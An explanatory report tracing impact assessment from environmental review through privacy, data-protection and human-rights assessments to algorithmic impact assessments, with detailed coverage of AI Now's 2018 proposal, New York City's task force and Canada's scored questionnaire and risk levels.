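# From algorithmic impact assessments to systemic-risk assessments of frontier AI models

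## What is an impact assessment, and which ones are compared here?

An impact assessment is a study of how a planned action would affect people or their surroundings, ideally finished before anyone commits to the action. The practice began with environmental assessments. The US National Environmental Policy Act took effect on January 1, 1970, and most countries now require environmental assessments for some projects. Later forms covered privacy, personal data and human rights. From 2018, researchers and governments extended the method to automated decision systems, meaning software that makes decisions about people or helps a human make them. Public agencies were already using such systems in policing, criminal justice and school placement. The main worries were unfairness, error and the loss of due process, which is a person's right to a fair procedure and to contest the result. Since 2023,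 developers of the most capable AI models have also assessed those models for catastrophic and society-wide harm, first under their own policies and then under EU and US state law.

*What Is Impact Assessment?*, a 2009 brief for newcomers from the International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA), gives a standard definition of impact as the difference between what would happen with the action and what would happen without it. An assessor therefore needs a baseline. Suppose caseworkers in a welfare office wrongly reject 4 of every 100 claims, and new software would wrongly reject 7. The impact is 3 extra wrongful rejections per 100 claims. The software may also wrongly reject different people than the caseworkers did, so a study that counted only totals would miss a shift of errors onto, say, claimants who speak little English.

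### The general procedure

The stages of an impact assessment differ little from one field to another. The *Impact Assessment* page of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty, lists seven stages for environmental projects, and the welfare office could use the same sequence.

The office begins with screening, when it decides whether the purchase needs a full assessment, a partial one or none. Next comes scoping, when the assessors choose which effects to study and which alternatives to compare, including the option of not going ahead. An effect that nobody lists during scoping will probably not appear in the report. In *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021) studied environmental, fiscal, privacy, data protection and human rights assessments. They concluded that an "impact" is always a proxy for harm, a version of it that an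 institution can measure and record. They point out that a building project's effect on a city's tax base is much easier to quantify than its effect on a neighborhood's sense of community, so assessors are more likely to leave out the effect on community.

The assessors then predict the effects of the preferred plan and of the alternatives. For the welfare office, this could mean running the software on old claims and comparing its answers with what caseworkers later found to be true. The assessors use the predictions to write a mitigation plan, which covers ways to avoid harms, reduce them or compensate for them. The office might have a caseworker confirm every rejection, or remove a data field that closely correlates with ethnicity. The assessors present the predictions and the plan in a report with a summary for lay readers, and public authorities and members of the public comment on it.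 Someone decides whether to approve the project, and on what conditions, only after these comments.

After approval, someone monitors whether the predicted effects and the promised mitigation materialized, and deals with harms that nobody foresaw. This stage probably matters more for software than for a bridge, because developers keep updating and scaling a system after its release. Assessing a system before deployment leaves time to change the design, but as Watkins and colleagues note, the impacts that are hardest to predict may be the most important to observe, and they may appear only in use.

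The AI field has kept this sequence almost intact. The ISO/IEC standard *AI system impact assessment* (2025) has clauses on timing, scope, thresholds for sensitive uses, analysis, reporting, approval and monitoring. No version of the procedure reduces harm by itself, because it supplies information to someone who may lack the power or the wish to act on it.

### Four older forms

According to ACUS's *National Environmental Policy Act* entry, in a sourcebook from the US government's advisory body on administrative procedure, the 1969 act was the first federal statute to use an "impact statement". The US Congress's *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969*, as amended through July 2025, makes a federal agency write an environmental impact statement when a proposed action has a reasonably foreseeable significant effect on the human environment. If the effect is not significant, or nobody knows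 whether it is, the agency normally writes a shorter environmental assessment of at most 75 pages. That document explains either why the agency found no significant impact or why it needs to prepare the full statement. A full statement may run to 150 pages, or 300 for an extraordinarily complex project, and must cover:

- the reasonably foreseeable effects, including the adverse ones that the agency cannot avoid
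- a reasonable range of feasible alternatives, with the environmental cost of doing nothing
- the relation between short-term use of the environment and its long-term productivity
- any federal resources that the project would commit irreversibly.

The agency must also invite public comment when it announces that it will prepare a statement. Later assessments borrowed much from this design, especially the two levels of scrutiny, the comparison with alternatives and the public document. Under the act, an agency may also let a project's sponsor draft the statement, but the agency must supervise the work, evaluate the draft independently and take responsibility for the contents. This arrangement matters for AI because developers often assess their own products.

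Privacy impact assessments apply the method used for land and water to information systems. According to the law scholar Alessandro Mantelero in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024), they have been an important tool in various countries since the mid-1990s. In the United States, the E-Government Act of 2002 made them compulsory for federal agencies. *OMB Guidance for Implementing the Privacy Provisions of the E-Government Act* (Bolten, 2003), a memorandum from the White House budget office, requires agencies to complete one before they develop or buy a system that handles identifiable information about the public. The agency describes what it collects and why, who will receive the information, how people can decline or consent, and how it will keep the data secure. It must repeat or update the assessment when a change, such as merging two databases, creates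 new privacy risks.

Bolten's memorandum also requires that the assessment be approved by an official who neither bought the system nor conducted the assessment. The document must identify what choices the agency made as a result of the assessment, which gives outside readers at least some way to tell whether it influenced decisions or was a form completed after the fact. Agencies publish the document unless doing so would raise security concerns or reveal classified or sensitive information.

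The European Union then extended the duty to private companies. Article 35 of its *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) requires a data protection impact assessment wherever the use of personal data is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The duty falls on the "controller", the organization that decides why and how to use the data. One case the article names is a systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The welfare office's software would very likely qualify. The controller describes the processing, judges whether it is necessary and proportionate, assesses the risks to the people concerned and lists the safeguards. "Where appropriate", it also seeks those people's views.

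GDPR's main addition was to involve a regulator at the end of the process. If the assessment indicates that the processing would be high-risk without mitigating measures, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the data protection authority before starting. The authority has up to eight weeks, extendable by six, to give written advice, and it can also use its enforcement powers. Neither Article 35 nor Article 36 requires the controller to publish anything. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, adopted a common template for the assessment only in April 2026, and its *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026) explains that organizations may still use another method.

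Human rights impact assessment originated instead in standards for business conduct. The United Nations *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) set a non-binding standard of expected conduct for companies everywhere. A company should identify its actual and potential effects on human rights, act on the findings, track whether its response works and communicate what it has done. The aim is to understand "the specific impacts on specific people, given a specific context of operations". To do this, the company should consult the people who may be affected, directly where possible, and pay special attention to groups at greater risk of marginalization. It may include the assessment in its ordinary risk management only if it considers risks to rights-holders as well as risks to itself.

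This form has been weaker in practice than on paper. Mantelero observes that companies have mainly used it after a crisis, and that it lets them choose which remedies to adopt and how far to go. It still has considerable influence on AI because it covers every right. A data protection assessment in theory covers other rights too, but Mantelero finds that practitioners give those rights minimal attention.

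### Impact assessment and risk assessment

An impact assessment starts from people and a planned use. The assessor wants to know who will encounter the system, in what setting, and what would change for them. A risk assessment starts from a hazard, which *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) defines as a condition that can result in a system producing harm. The assessor then estimates how probable the harm is and how severe it would be. A common formula multiplies the two:

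risk = severity × likelihood

The choice of method can change which harm ranks first. Suppose the welfare software could cause two harms, with severity and likelihood each rated on an invented scale of 1 to 5. Wrongly ending a family's only income has severity 5 and likelihood 1, for a score of 5. A two-week delay in payment has severity 2 and likelihood 4, for a score of 8, so the formula ranks the delay first. The human rights tradition would rank the lost income first because it orders harms by severity, which the UN principles judge by scale, scope and whether anyone can remedy the damage. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022), a proposal written for the Council of Europe, follows that tradition and leaves probability out of the main assessment or considers it only afterwards. It does use likelihood at an early stage to decide how much consultation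 a project needs, but it still gives severity extra weight by adding a number for the gravity of the harm to a number for how many people it would affect.

The two methods also have separate histories. Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022), in *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*, trace algorithmic impact assessments to social and environmental review. Risk assessment has long been used in nuclear power, civil aviation, the transport of hazardous materials and civil engineering. They say an impact assessment covers the good and bad consequences of existing or planned projects, while a risk assessment covers only the bad consequences of planned ones. They also find that software engineers have mostly assessed risks to the organization that builds the software. In one taxonomy they review, two of the 64 software risks concern users.

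AI risk assessors have since turned to harms in the wider world. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), assessors work through a list of hazards, organized by aspects of a system such as its capabilities and areas of knowledge. For each hazard, they write a scenario that runs from an initiating event through intermediate steps to a harm. They then grade the harm on a six-level scale, whose dimensions include deaths, economic damage and environmental impact. The assessment does not have to involve a particular welfare office or claimant.

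Not everyone distinguishes impact assessments from risk assessments. Mantelero writes that EU legislation on the digital society uses the two terms interchangeably. The GDPR, for example, requires an "impact assessment" to include an assessment of risks. The ISO/IEC standard takes a middle position, in which an organization uses its knowledge of impacts in its overall risk assessment. An assessment's starting point is therefore a better guide to its method than its label, and it matters most when a product has no single planned use. Mantelero notes that large language models can serve so many purposes that they could affect any fundamental right. A hazard then gives an assessor a clearer place to start than affected people do, because it isn't obvious which people to consider first.

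### The instruments compared

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, a *provider* develops an AI model or system and puts it on the market, and a *deployer* uses a system in its own work, such as a hospital that buys triage software. The Act places special duties on *high-risk* systems, such as those used in hiring or in decisions on public benefits. A *general-purpose AI model*, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into many different products.

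The most advanced of these models may pose *systemic risk*, which the Act defines as risk that is specific to such models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact may come from a model's reach or from harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Fundamental rights therefore appear on both sides of the comparison. A voluntary *Code of Practice* from July 2025 explains how providers can meet their duties, and its chapter on safety and security is relevant here. The *AI Office*, part of the European Commission, supervises the providers.

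A *safety framework* is an AI developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. These tests, called *model evaluations*, examine what a model can do, what it tends to do and what a determined user can make it do. Many assessments, old and new, also use *risk tiers*, which are defined levels of impact, capability or risk that trigger specific duties when a system or model reaches them.

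Watkins and colleagues describe accountability as a relationship between an actor, who gives an account of a system's impact, and a forum, which judges that account and can demand changes. The table lists the actor and forum for each instrument, though some of those listed as forums have little power to demand anything. Dates for the AI Act are adoption dates.

| Date | Instrument | Who assesses | What they assess | Who receives the result |
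|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Algorithmic impact assessment, a proposal from the AI Now Institute, a New York research group | The public agency that uses or plans to use a system | Its existing and proposed automated decision systems | The public, including outside researchers |
| 2019 | Canada's algorithmic impact assessment, a compulsory questionnaire | The federal department responsible for a system | An automated decision system and its planned use | The department's own officials and the public |
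| From 2023 | Developers' safety frameworks | The developer of a model | The model's dangerous capabilities and the safeguards around them | The developer's leadership, and the public so far as the developer publishes |
| June 2024 | AI Act, Article 27: fundamental-rights impact assessment | Certain deployers of high-risk AI systems | The effect of a planned use on fundamental rights | The national market surveillance authority |
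| June 2024; Code of Practice July 2025 | AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk | The systemic risks of a model across the EU | The AI Office, in a document called a Model Report |

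## What did the AI Now Institute propose in 2018?

In 2018, few public agencies in the United States had to disclose anything about the automated decision systems they used or planned to buy. Courts used software to estimate whether defendants would reoffend, police departments to forecast crime, welfare agencies to allocate benefits, and school districts to rate teachers. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), a report for the AI Now Institute, argued that the public learned about these systems mainly from journalists, researchers and records requests, and that even governments struggled to assess them. It described a University of Maryland project in which students and faculty sent records requests about criminal risk assessment software to agencies in all fifty states. The replies varied so much that they were hard to compare, and students sometimes had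 to explain to the officials handling the requests what a criminal justice algorithm was.

Reisman and colleagues wanted each agency to study a system before committing to it, publish the study, and let outsiders contest it. They took the idea directly from the four older forms of assessment.

### The process, in order

An agency begins by publishing its own definition of "automated decision system". A system that falls outside this definition escapes the whole process. The agency should not have to assess a spell-checker used on meeting notes, but too narrow a definition could leave out the software that assigns school places or housing. The GDPR's definition of profiling would miss some police tools because they score locations, not people. Reisman and colleagues also want the definition to cover how people use the software, since the effect of a risk score depends on what officials enter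 and how a judge interprets the score. Even an agency that believes it has no such systems must publish a definition, so that outsiders can check whether that belief is reasonable.

The agency then discloses each system that it uses or proposes to use. A welfare office considering software to screen claims would announce the software's purpose and scope, the internal rules for using it and its start date. Seattle had begun publishing a list of its surveillance technologies under a local ordinance, but by March 2018 it had not started writing the required reports on tools it already owned.

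Next, the office carries out a self-assessment, in which it looks for possible inaccuracy, bias and harm to the affected communities and sets out how it would deal with each problem. It should talk to those communities before the formal comment period, and it has to explain why the system would benefit them on balance. It writes up the assessment in enough detail for experts to scrutinize, with a summary for everyone else.

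The fourth disclosure is a plan for giving outside researchers access once the system is running, for example within six months. Researchers would often need training data or a record of past decisions, but many could work without the source code. Their work matters because some harms can be seen only across many cases. An explanation of one police stop in New York would not have revealed that over 80 percent of the people stopped under the city's "stop and frisk" policy were Black or Latino men. The agency would keep a public log of who received access and why, and the researchers would publish their findings.

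The agency must make these four disclosures in this order, before it finalizes the decision to use a new system. Members of the public can then comment on each part or on a single document. A period for legal challenge follows, in which anyone who thinks that the agency hid a system or overlooked an important harm can complain to an oversight body or go to court if the agency refuses to fix the problem. Finally, the agency renews the assessment on a regular schedule. Reisman and colleagues suggest every two years. If neither the system nor its setting has changed much, a minimal update is enough, but the public can comment and challenge again.

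The agency makes every decision itself until the challenge period, so the challenge is the strongest part of the design, but it is also the least developed. Reisman and colleagues say the public should be able to stop a system that "fails to benefit affected communities", but they don't say how a court should apply this test to software that helps some residents and hurts others.

### The harms in view

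The self-assessment covers fairness, justice, due process and disparate impact. Disparate impact means that a practice burdens one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. Software can have this effect without using race, because other data, such as a person's address, may closely track race. Due process is a concern because people cannot effectively contest a decision if they don't know that software contributed to it or how.

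Reisman and colleagues also distinguish harms of allocation from harms of representation. An allocative harm denies a group a resource or opportunity, as when a lender refuses mortgages to everyone in a particular zip code. A representational harm reinforces a group's subordination. Their example is Google's photo software, which labeled images of Black people as "gorillas". The label didn't deny anyone a loan or a job, so an assessor who counted only wrongful decisions would have missed this harm.

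Cultural and social harms are hard to predict because they vary between communities, and assessors tend to notice the effects on the dominant culture. Reisman and colleagues cite a highway plan in Corpus Christi, Texas, where environmental assessors failed to anticipate that the road would further segregate a historically Black neighborhood. Residents later won a multimillion-dollar settlement from the Federal Highway Administration. Public notice and comment are supposed to prevent such omissions, but environmental reviews already included public comment, so this case is some evidence that a comment period can fail.

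### Palantir in New Orleans

The report's main example of secrecy was a predictive policing program in New Orleans, which The Verge (2018) had revealed weeks earlier. Since 2012, the city's police had worked with Palantir, a data-mining company, to predict who would commit violence or become a victim of it. Palantir provided its software free, as philanthropy, so the agreement never went through public procurement. The president of the city council and the head of its criminal justice committee had not heard of it.

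The software linked people through shared addresses, cars, social media posts and police records. Analysts started from the victims of every shooting between 2011 and 2013 and listed about 3,900 people at highest risk because of their connections to a victim or a shooter. The police used such lists to choose people for a program that threatened them with full prosecution if they reoffended and offered job training and health services if they cooperated. The data included cards that officers filled in after encounters with residents, even when they made no arrest. The police chief had made the number of cards a measure of officers' performance. People in heavily policed areas would probably have accumulated more recorded connections whatever they had done, which could create a disparate impact.

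Two weeks after the story, the mayor's office said it would not renew the agreement (The Verge, *New Orleans Ends Its Palantir Predictive Policing Program*, 2018). A man convicted of racketeering and drug conspiracy challenged his convictions, arguing that prosecutors had not disclosed any relevant evidence from Palantir's software. The district attorney's office replied that the software had played no role in his case.

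Reisman and colleagues argue that an assessment before deployment would have led to more rigorous review and possibly rejection. The case supports their rule that an assessment should cover a system "no matter how it was acquired", since a check tied to purchasing would have missed donated software. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the process, because the council had no power to approve or reject police contracts and comments would have gone to the same administration that wanted the software. Publicity probably helped end the program, although the mayor was about to leave office and the agreement had been due to expire days before the story appeared.

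### Regulators, trade secrets and box-ticking

In 2018 the closest legal equivalent to AI Now's proposal was the GDPR's data protection impact assessment, which was about to become compulsory in the EU. Reisman and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance but note that the GDPR assessment lacks publication, review by outside researchers, and a way for individuals to challenge the result. Their proposal covers only public agencies. The GDPR is stronger in one respect, because it requires organizations to consult a regulator about high risks, while the AI Now process relies on residents and researchers to notice a problem and pursue it.

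Vendors could block the process by claiming that their systems are trade secrets. Reisman and colleagues reply that a company may have legitimate secrets, but these are unlikely to include the existence of a system, its purpose or the results of the agency's own assessment. They want agencies to raise the matter before signing a contract, and they say vendors should at least waive secrecy for information about testing, performance and disparate impact. If a vendor refuses outside review, the agency learns before paying that the product conflicts with public accountability. They also expect vendors that are easy to scrutinize to win more business. This approach works best when several companies want the contract, because an agency already tied to one supplier has much less leverage.

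Reisman and colleagues foresaw that officials might complete the assessment as a formality and then ignore it, and they proposed the challenge period as the safeguard. Later critics have doubted whether an organization can usefully assess itself. Outside researchers might also end up doing unpaid work for the government, while in-house auditors might adopt the interests of the agency they audit. Proposed remedies include paying external auditors and funding an independent oversight body similar to an inspector general's office.

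### An earlier proposal for police departments

The AI Now proposal built partly on *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing* (Selbst 2018), a paper by the law scholar Andrew Selbst that had circulated since 2017. Selbst argued that police should have to write an "algorithmic impact statement" before adopting predictive software. Police departments were buying tools without knowing whether they worked or whom they harmed, and had little incentive to find out. Selbst cited two rigorous evaluations, in Chicago and Shreveport, Louisiana, that found no benefit over traditional policing.

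Selbst follows the National Environmental Policy Act closely. Its regulations at the time listed six requirements for an environmental impact statement, and he carries over five almost unchanged. The sixth, on alternatives outside the agency's jurisdiction, matters less for police. A police department would compare alternatives, including doing nothing, name the one it prefers, and describe how it would mitigate harm. It would measure the effectiveness and disparate impact of each design. Doing nothing is an important option because existing police practice may also discriminate, and the department needs to know whether the software would make things better or worse. The public would comment twice, first on the scope of the study and then on a draft.

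The two proposals have different strengths. Reisman and colleagues ask an agency to justify the system it wants, whereas Selbst would require it to compare that system with others. Reisman and colleagues also provide for continuing access and regular renewal. Selbst acknowledges that a statement written once could become outdated when the police update the software or the population changes. He mentions mandatory monitoring as one possible remedy but leaves the choice open.

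Selbst is also more explicit about what courts should do. Under the environmental act, an agency that follows the procedure may identify a serious harm and go ahead anyway. He argues that a law on algorithmic statements could let judges review the department's choice itself, but without replacing its judgment with their own. He responds to concerns about cost by saying that some expense is desirable, because cheap technology encourages thoughtless adoption. A department might also avoid the full statement if it could show early on that its software had no significant disparate impact. He also addresses the moral objection that comparing options in this way treats discrimination as something police may accept in exchange for other benefits.

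Selbst expected the statements mainly to produce information, and did not promise that they would end discrimination. He thought further political action would probably be necessary if they revealed serious harm.

### New York City's task force

New York City had begun to consider these questions before the AI Now report. *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019), a critical history published by AI Now, describes how the city's bill was weakened. In August 2017, Council Member James Vacca introduced a bill that would have required agencies to publish the source code of certain systems and let members of the public test them. City officials objected that this would create security risks and help people game the systems. A later draft required a public list of systems instead of the source code. The version the council passed in December, by 47 votes to 0, dropped every disclosure requirement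 and only set up a task force to make recommendations.

The task force began work in May 2018 with city officials and outside experts, including Meredith Whittaker, a co-author of the AI Now proposal. It had to advise on questions such as how people could get an explanation of a decision and how the city could detect disparate impact. It spent much of its time trying to define "automated decision system". Richardson reports that at a council hearing in April 2019, the chairs admitted that the members had not agreed on a definition or reviewed a single city system. The city also had no plan to give them a list of the systems in use.

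The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) acknowledged both problems in its final report. The law's definition was broad enough to cover an employee adding up figures in a spreadsheet, a problem similar to that of the spell-checker. Members could not agree on a replacement, but suggested that the city rank systems by features such as complexity and potential impact. They eventually reviewed four examples, from the transportation, police, education and fire departments.

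The report's main recommendation was a central body that would write guidelines, help agencies and collect information about the highest-priority systems. Agencies would assess some systems for disproportionate impact and hear from affected communities where this was legally permissible and feasible. These recommendations resembled parts of the AI Now process, but they included no firm duty to publish before acquisition and no new right to challenge an assessment. Members disagreed over whether the central body should have enforcement powers, so the report did not recommend any. The recommendations were only advisory.

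On the day the task force published its report in November 2019, Mayor Bill de Blasio ordered the creation of an algorithms management and policy officer. A week later, a council member introduced a bill to require annual reporting on the systems that agencies used. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a campaign group, judged in *Automated Decision System Task Force* (2019) that the task force had produced only broad ideas that the city could have had without it. Neither the group nor AI Now was neutral, since both had pressed the city for more disclosure. But the task force's own account confirms the central complaint, that its members saw very few of the systems they were advising on. Canada's federal government had departments score each system with a questionnaire, which avoided a long search for a perfect definition.

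### The Algorithmic Accountability Act

Members of Congress proposed applying the idea to companies instead of public agencies. They first introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2019 and reintroduced it in 2025, according to EPIC (2025), a privacy group that supports the bill. The bill concerns systems that make or support important decisions about people's lives, such as those about jobs, housing, health care and education. The Office of Rep. Yvette Clarke, the House sponsor, says the bill would require large companies to assess the automated systems they use and sell.

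PolicyRisk's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025*, a summary of the Senate version, lists annual receipts above $50 million as one of the thresholds for coverage. Companies above it would document their data, tests, differences in performance between groups and steps to reduce harm. They would repeat the assessments over time and send summary reports to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, which would maintain a public repository. The bill would add a regulator, which the AI Now process lacked, but it would cover a different set of organizations.

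Neither version has advanced beyond committee. Senator Ron Wyden introduced the Senate bill on June 25, 2025, and it was still before the Commerce Committee in September 2026, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025). The House bill, introduced on September 19, 2025 with only Democratic sponsors, was still before the Energy and Commerce Committee in August 2026, according to LegiScan. Both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends in early January 2027.

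## How does Canada's questionnaire turn answers into duties?

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect on April 1, 2019, requires federal departments to complete algorithmic impact assessments. A department answers mostly multiple-choice questions about an automated decision system, and the answers produce a score that puts the system in one of four levels. The level determines what else the department must do, such as asking outside experts to review the system or having a person make the final decision. The directive comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets administrative policy for the rest of the government, so it binds departments as an internal rule rather than an act of Parliament.

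### Which systems need an assessment

Canada's definition of an automated decision system looks as broad as the one that New York City's task force struggled with. It covers "any technology that either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". But the directive applies only when such a system contributes to an administrative decision, which is an official decision that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives five conditions, all of which a system must meet:

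- A federal department uses it.
- The department developed, bought or significantly modified it after April 1, 2020.
- It makes or supports an administrative decision at any point in the process.
- It replaces or assists human judgment.
- It is in use and affects real people or businesses, even if only in a pilot.

The condition about judgment excludes the kind of spreadsheet that caused difficulty in New York. Software that calculates a cost from published prices needs no assessment, and neither does software that turns away applicants under 18 because a regulation clearly sets that age. Software that estimates the probability of fraud does need one, even if an officer makes the final decision. So does software that only summarizes an applicant's file for the officer. The requirement therefore covers many systems that most people wouldn't call AI.

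The directive covers about 97 federal institutions. It doesn't cover the Canada Revenue Agency, because of the agency's founding law. This is probably the largest gap, since the agency deals with so many people. The directive covers the Department of National Defence but not the Canadian Armed Forces. National security systems are exempt, but the Secretariat advises departments to follow as many of the requirements as they safely can. A department that can't meet a requirement may ask a government review board for an exception.

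Responsibility for the assessment falls on the assistant deputy minister in charge of the program that will use the system, or on another official chosen by the head of the department. The directive has no equivalent of the US rule that an independent official must approve a privacy impact assessment, so the responsible official may also be the one who most wants the software.

The department completes the questionnaire twice, first at the beginning of the design phase, when the result can still shape the system, and again just before launch, to check that the answers describe what the developers built. It publishes the second version in English and French on the government's open data portal. After that, it reviews the assessment on a schedule it sets and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The directive's 2021 text required an update only after such a change (Treasury Board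 of Canada Secretariat, 2021), and the scheduled reviews were added later.

### How the points add up

The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. Each scored answer carries a fixed number of points. In an example from the notes to *aia-eia-js*, the Government of Canada's open-source code for the questionnaire, "Yes" adds 3 points and "No" adds none. Two of the tool's managers told Kaye (2024, *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*) that the Secretariat sets the points for each question by judging how much it matters compared with the others.

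The table shows the weight of each area. The last column gives invented scores for the welfare office's claim-screening software, as if a Canadian federal department wanted to use it.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of total | Invented score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% | 8 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% | 5 |
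| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% | 28 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% | 30 |
| **Risk total** | **65** | **169** | | **92** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | 13% | 6 |
| Other mitigation | 37 | 67 | 87% | 56 |
| **Mitigation total** | **41** | **77** | | **62** |

The Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists the questions in a revised questionnaire. In the impact area, the department states whether the effects of a decision are reversible and how long they could last. The department also rates the possible effects on people's rights, dignity, privacy, health and economic interests, and on the environment, from "little to no impact" to "very high impact", and explains each rating. It also rates the effect of wrongly including or overlooking someone. In the data area, it reports whether the system uses personal information, who collected the data, how secret the data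 are and whether the system analyzes images or free text. The algorithm questions cover trade secrets, outputs that are hard to explain, and data that could stand in for a protected characteristic such as race.

Many of these answers are factual, but the department uses its own judgment to rate impacts. One careful team could rate a loss of income as "moderate" and another could rate the same loss as "high", which would give them different totals, so a score of 92 out of 169 is less exact than it looks.

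The score measures how risky the whole project is, and the severity of harm to people accounts for less than a third of it. Data questions are worth slightly more than impact questions. A system that received every available impact point and no others would score 31 percent, which is only Level II. A real system with such severe effects would almost certainly receive points elsewhere, for instance because it used personal information.

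### From a score to a level

The department divides its score by 169 to get a percentage. Level I, "little to no impact", covers 0 to 25 percent; Level II, "moderate impact", 26 to 50 percent; Level III, "high impact", 51 to 75 percent; and Level IV, "very high impact", 76 to 100 percent.

Before this step, mitigation can lower the score. If the department earns at least 80 percent of the mitigation points, the tool deducts 15 percent from the raw risk score. Below 80 percent it deducts nothing. For the invented welfare software, the calculation goes like this:

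1. The raw score is 92, and 92 ÷ 169 = 54 percent, which is Level III.
2. The mitigation score is 62, and 62 ÷ 77 = 80.5 percent, which is just enough for the deduction.
3. Fifteen percent of 92 is 13.8, so the current score is 92 − 13.8 = 78.2.
4. Finally, 78.2 ÷ 169 = 46 percent, which is Level II.

This calculation treats the 15 percent as a share of the raw score, which is the most natural reading of the Secretariat's wording. Subtracting 15 percentage points instead would give 39 percent, which is also Level II.

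Because of the threshold, a single mitigation point can change a system's level. With a mitigation score of 61, the department would have 79 percent of the points, so it would get no deduction and the system would be at Level III. With one more point, the system would drop to Level II, where, as the next table shows, a person no longer has to make the final decision. The deduction can change the level only of systems with raw scores slightly above a boundary. A raw score between 51 and about 58 percent can fall from Level III to Level II, and one between 76 and about 88 percent can fall from Level IV to Level III. A system with a raw score above about 88 percent stays at Level IV regardless of mitigation.

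A department can also earn the deduction without consulting anyone. The consultation questions are worth 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so the other questions can supply 87 percent of the total. Reisman and colleagues made public participation central to their process, but here it is one of many ways to collect points. Several other mitigation questions cover things the directive already requires, such as a way for people to challenge a decision, so part of the deduction may reward a department for following the rules.

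In the design phase, the department answers many of the questions by saying what it will do, and in the implementation phase by saying what it has done. The first score can therefore rest on promises, which is a good reason for the second assessment. If a department later adopts safeguards because its level requires them, the level does not change unless the department completes a new assessment.

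### Unknown answers

If a department doesn't know the answer to a question, the Secretariat tells it to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but it makes a system look safer when the department doesn't know the answer to a risk question.

Suppose that 8 of the welfare software's 92 risk points came from questions about how the vendor built the algorithm, and the vendor refused to answer them. The department would enter the lowest option for each question and get a raw score of 84, which is 49.7 percent, or Level II, before any deduction for mitigation. The software would be just as risky, but the department would know less about it. A rule that assigned the highest score to unanswered questions would give departments a reason to get answers, though it would push some harmless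 systems into a higher level.

The revised list of questions reduces this problem for some questions. A department can answer "Unsure" when it doesn't know whether the training data represent the people it serves or contain biases that could lead to discrimination, but it must explain why. The Secretariat's list doesn't show how many points each answer carries, so it's unclear whether answering "Unsure" raises the score.

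Reviewers can catch some of these errors. The Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) tells them to check the answers against the evidence first and to confirm the level. If they find discrepancies, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with them. But peer review begins at Level II, so if missing answers put a system in Level I, the directive doesn't require an outside expert to look at it.

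### What each level requires

At every level, a department must consult its lawyers, test the system for bias, monitor the results and tell people how they can challenge a decision. Other duties depend on the level, and the table lists the main ones in the directive's 2023 text.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
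| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice wherever the department offers the service | The same, plus published documentation about the system | As Level III |
| Explanation | A general explanation of common results, which the department publishes | An explanation to each person whom the department refuses a benefit or service, or against whom it takes regulatory action | As Level II | As Level II |
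| Human involvement | The system may decide alone | The system may decide alone | A person must make the final decision | As Level III |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation and recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval before launch | None | None | The head of the department | The Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers |

From Level II upward, the department must also complete a Gender-based Analysis Plus, a study of how the system may affect people differently according to factors such as gender, age, disability and race. Kaye reports that immigration lawyers learned from one such analysis that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how a work-permit system categorized applicants.

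The largest change comes between Levels II and III. A Level II system may refuse someone a benefit with no person involved, although the department must explain the refusal. At Level III, a person has to make the final decision, and the department's most senior official has to approve the system. Human involvement offers less protection if officers usually accept what the software recommends. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, a Secretariat staff paper by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, notes that this tendency, known as automation bias, may interfere with human oversight.

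The department selects the experts for peer review, who may come from universities, other governments, nongovernmental organizations or private firms. It may pay them, although the Secretariat lists payment among the possible conflicts of interest that reviewers should disclose. The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before launch, but it doesn't have to accept the recommendations.

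Nearly all of these duties are procedural. The directive requires a department to test for bias, but it doesn't set an error rate, or a difference in error rates between groups, at which the department must stop. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, said in remarks recorded by openparliament.ca that people implementing it had looked for the standard they needed to meet, but that nobody had developed one. No score prohibits a system either, and even a Level IV system can go ahead if the ministers on the Treasury Board agree.

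### A published assessment

Employment and Social Development Canada, the department that runs employment insurance, published an assessment of a machine learning model that helps it decide which older claims to recalculate. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for this model report a raw risk score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The current score is also 30, so the mitigation score led to no deduction, and the model was rated Level I.

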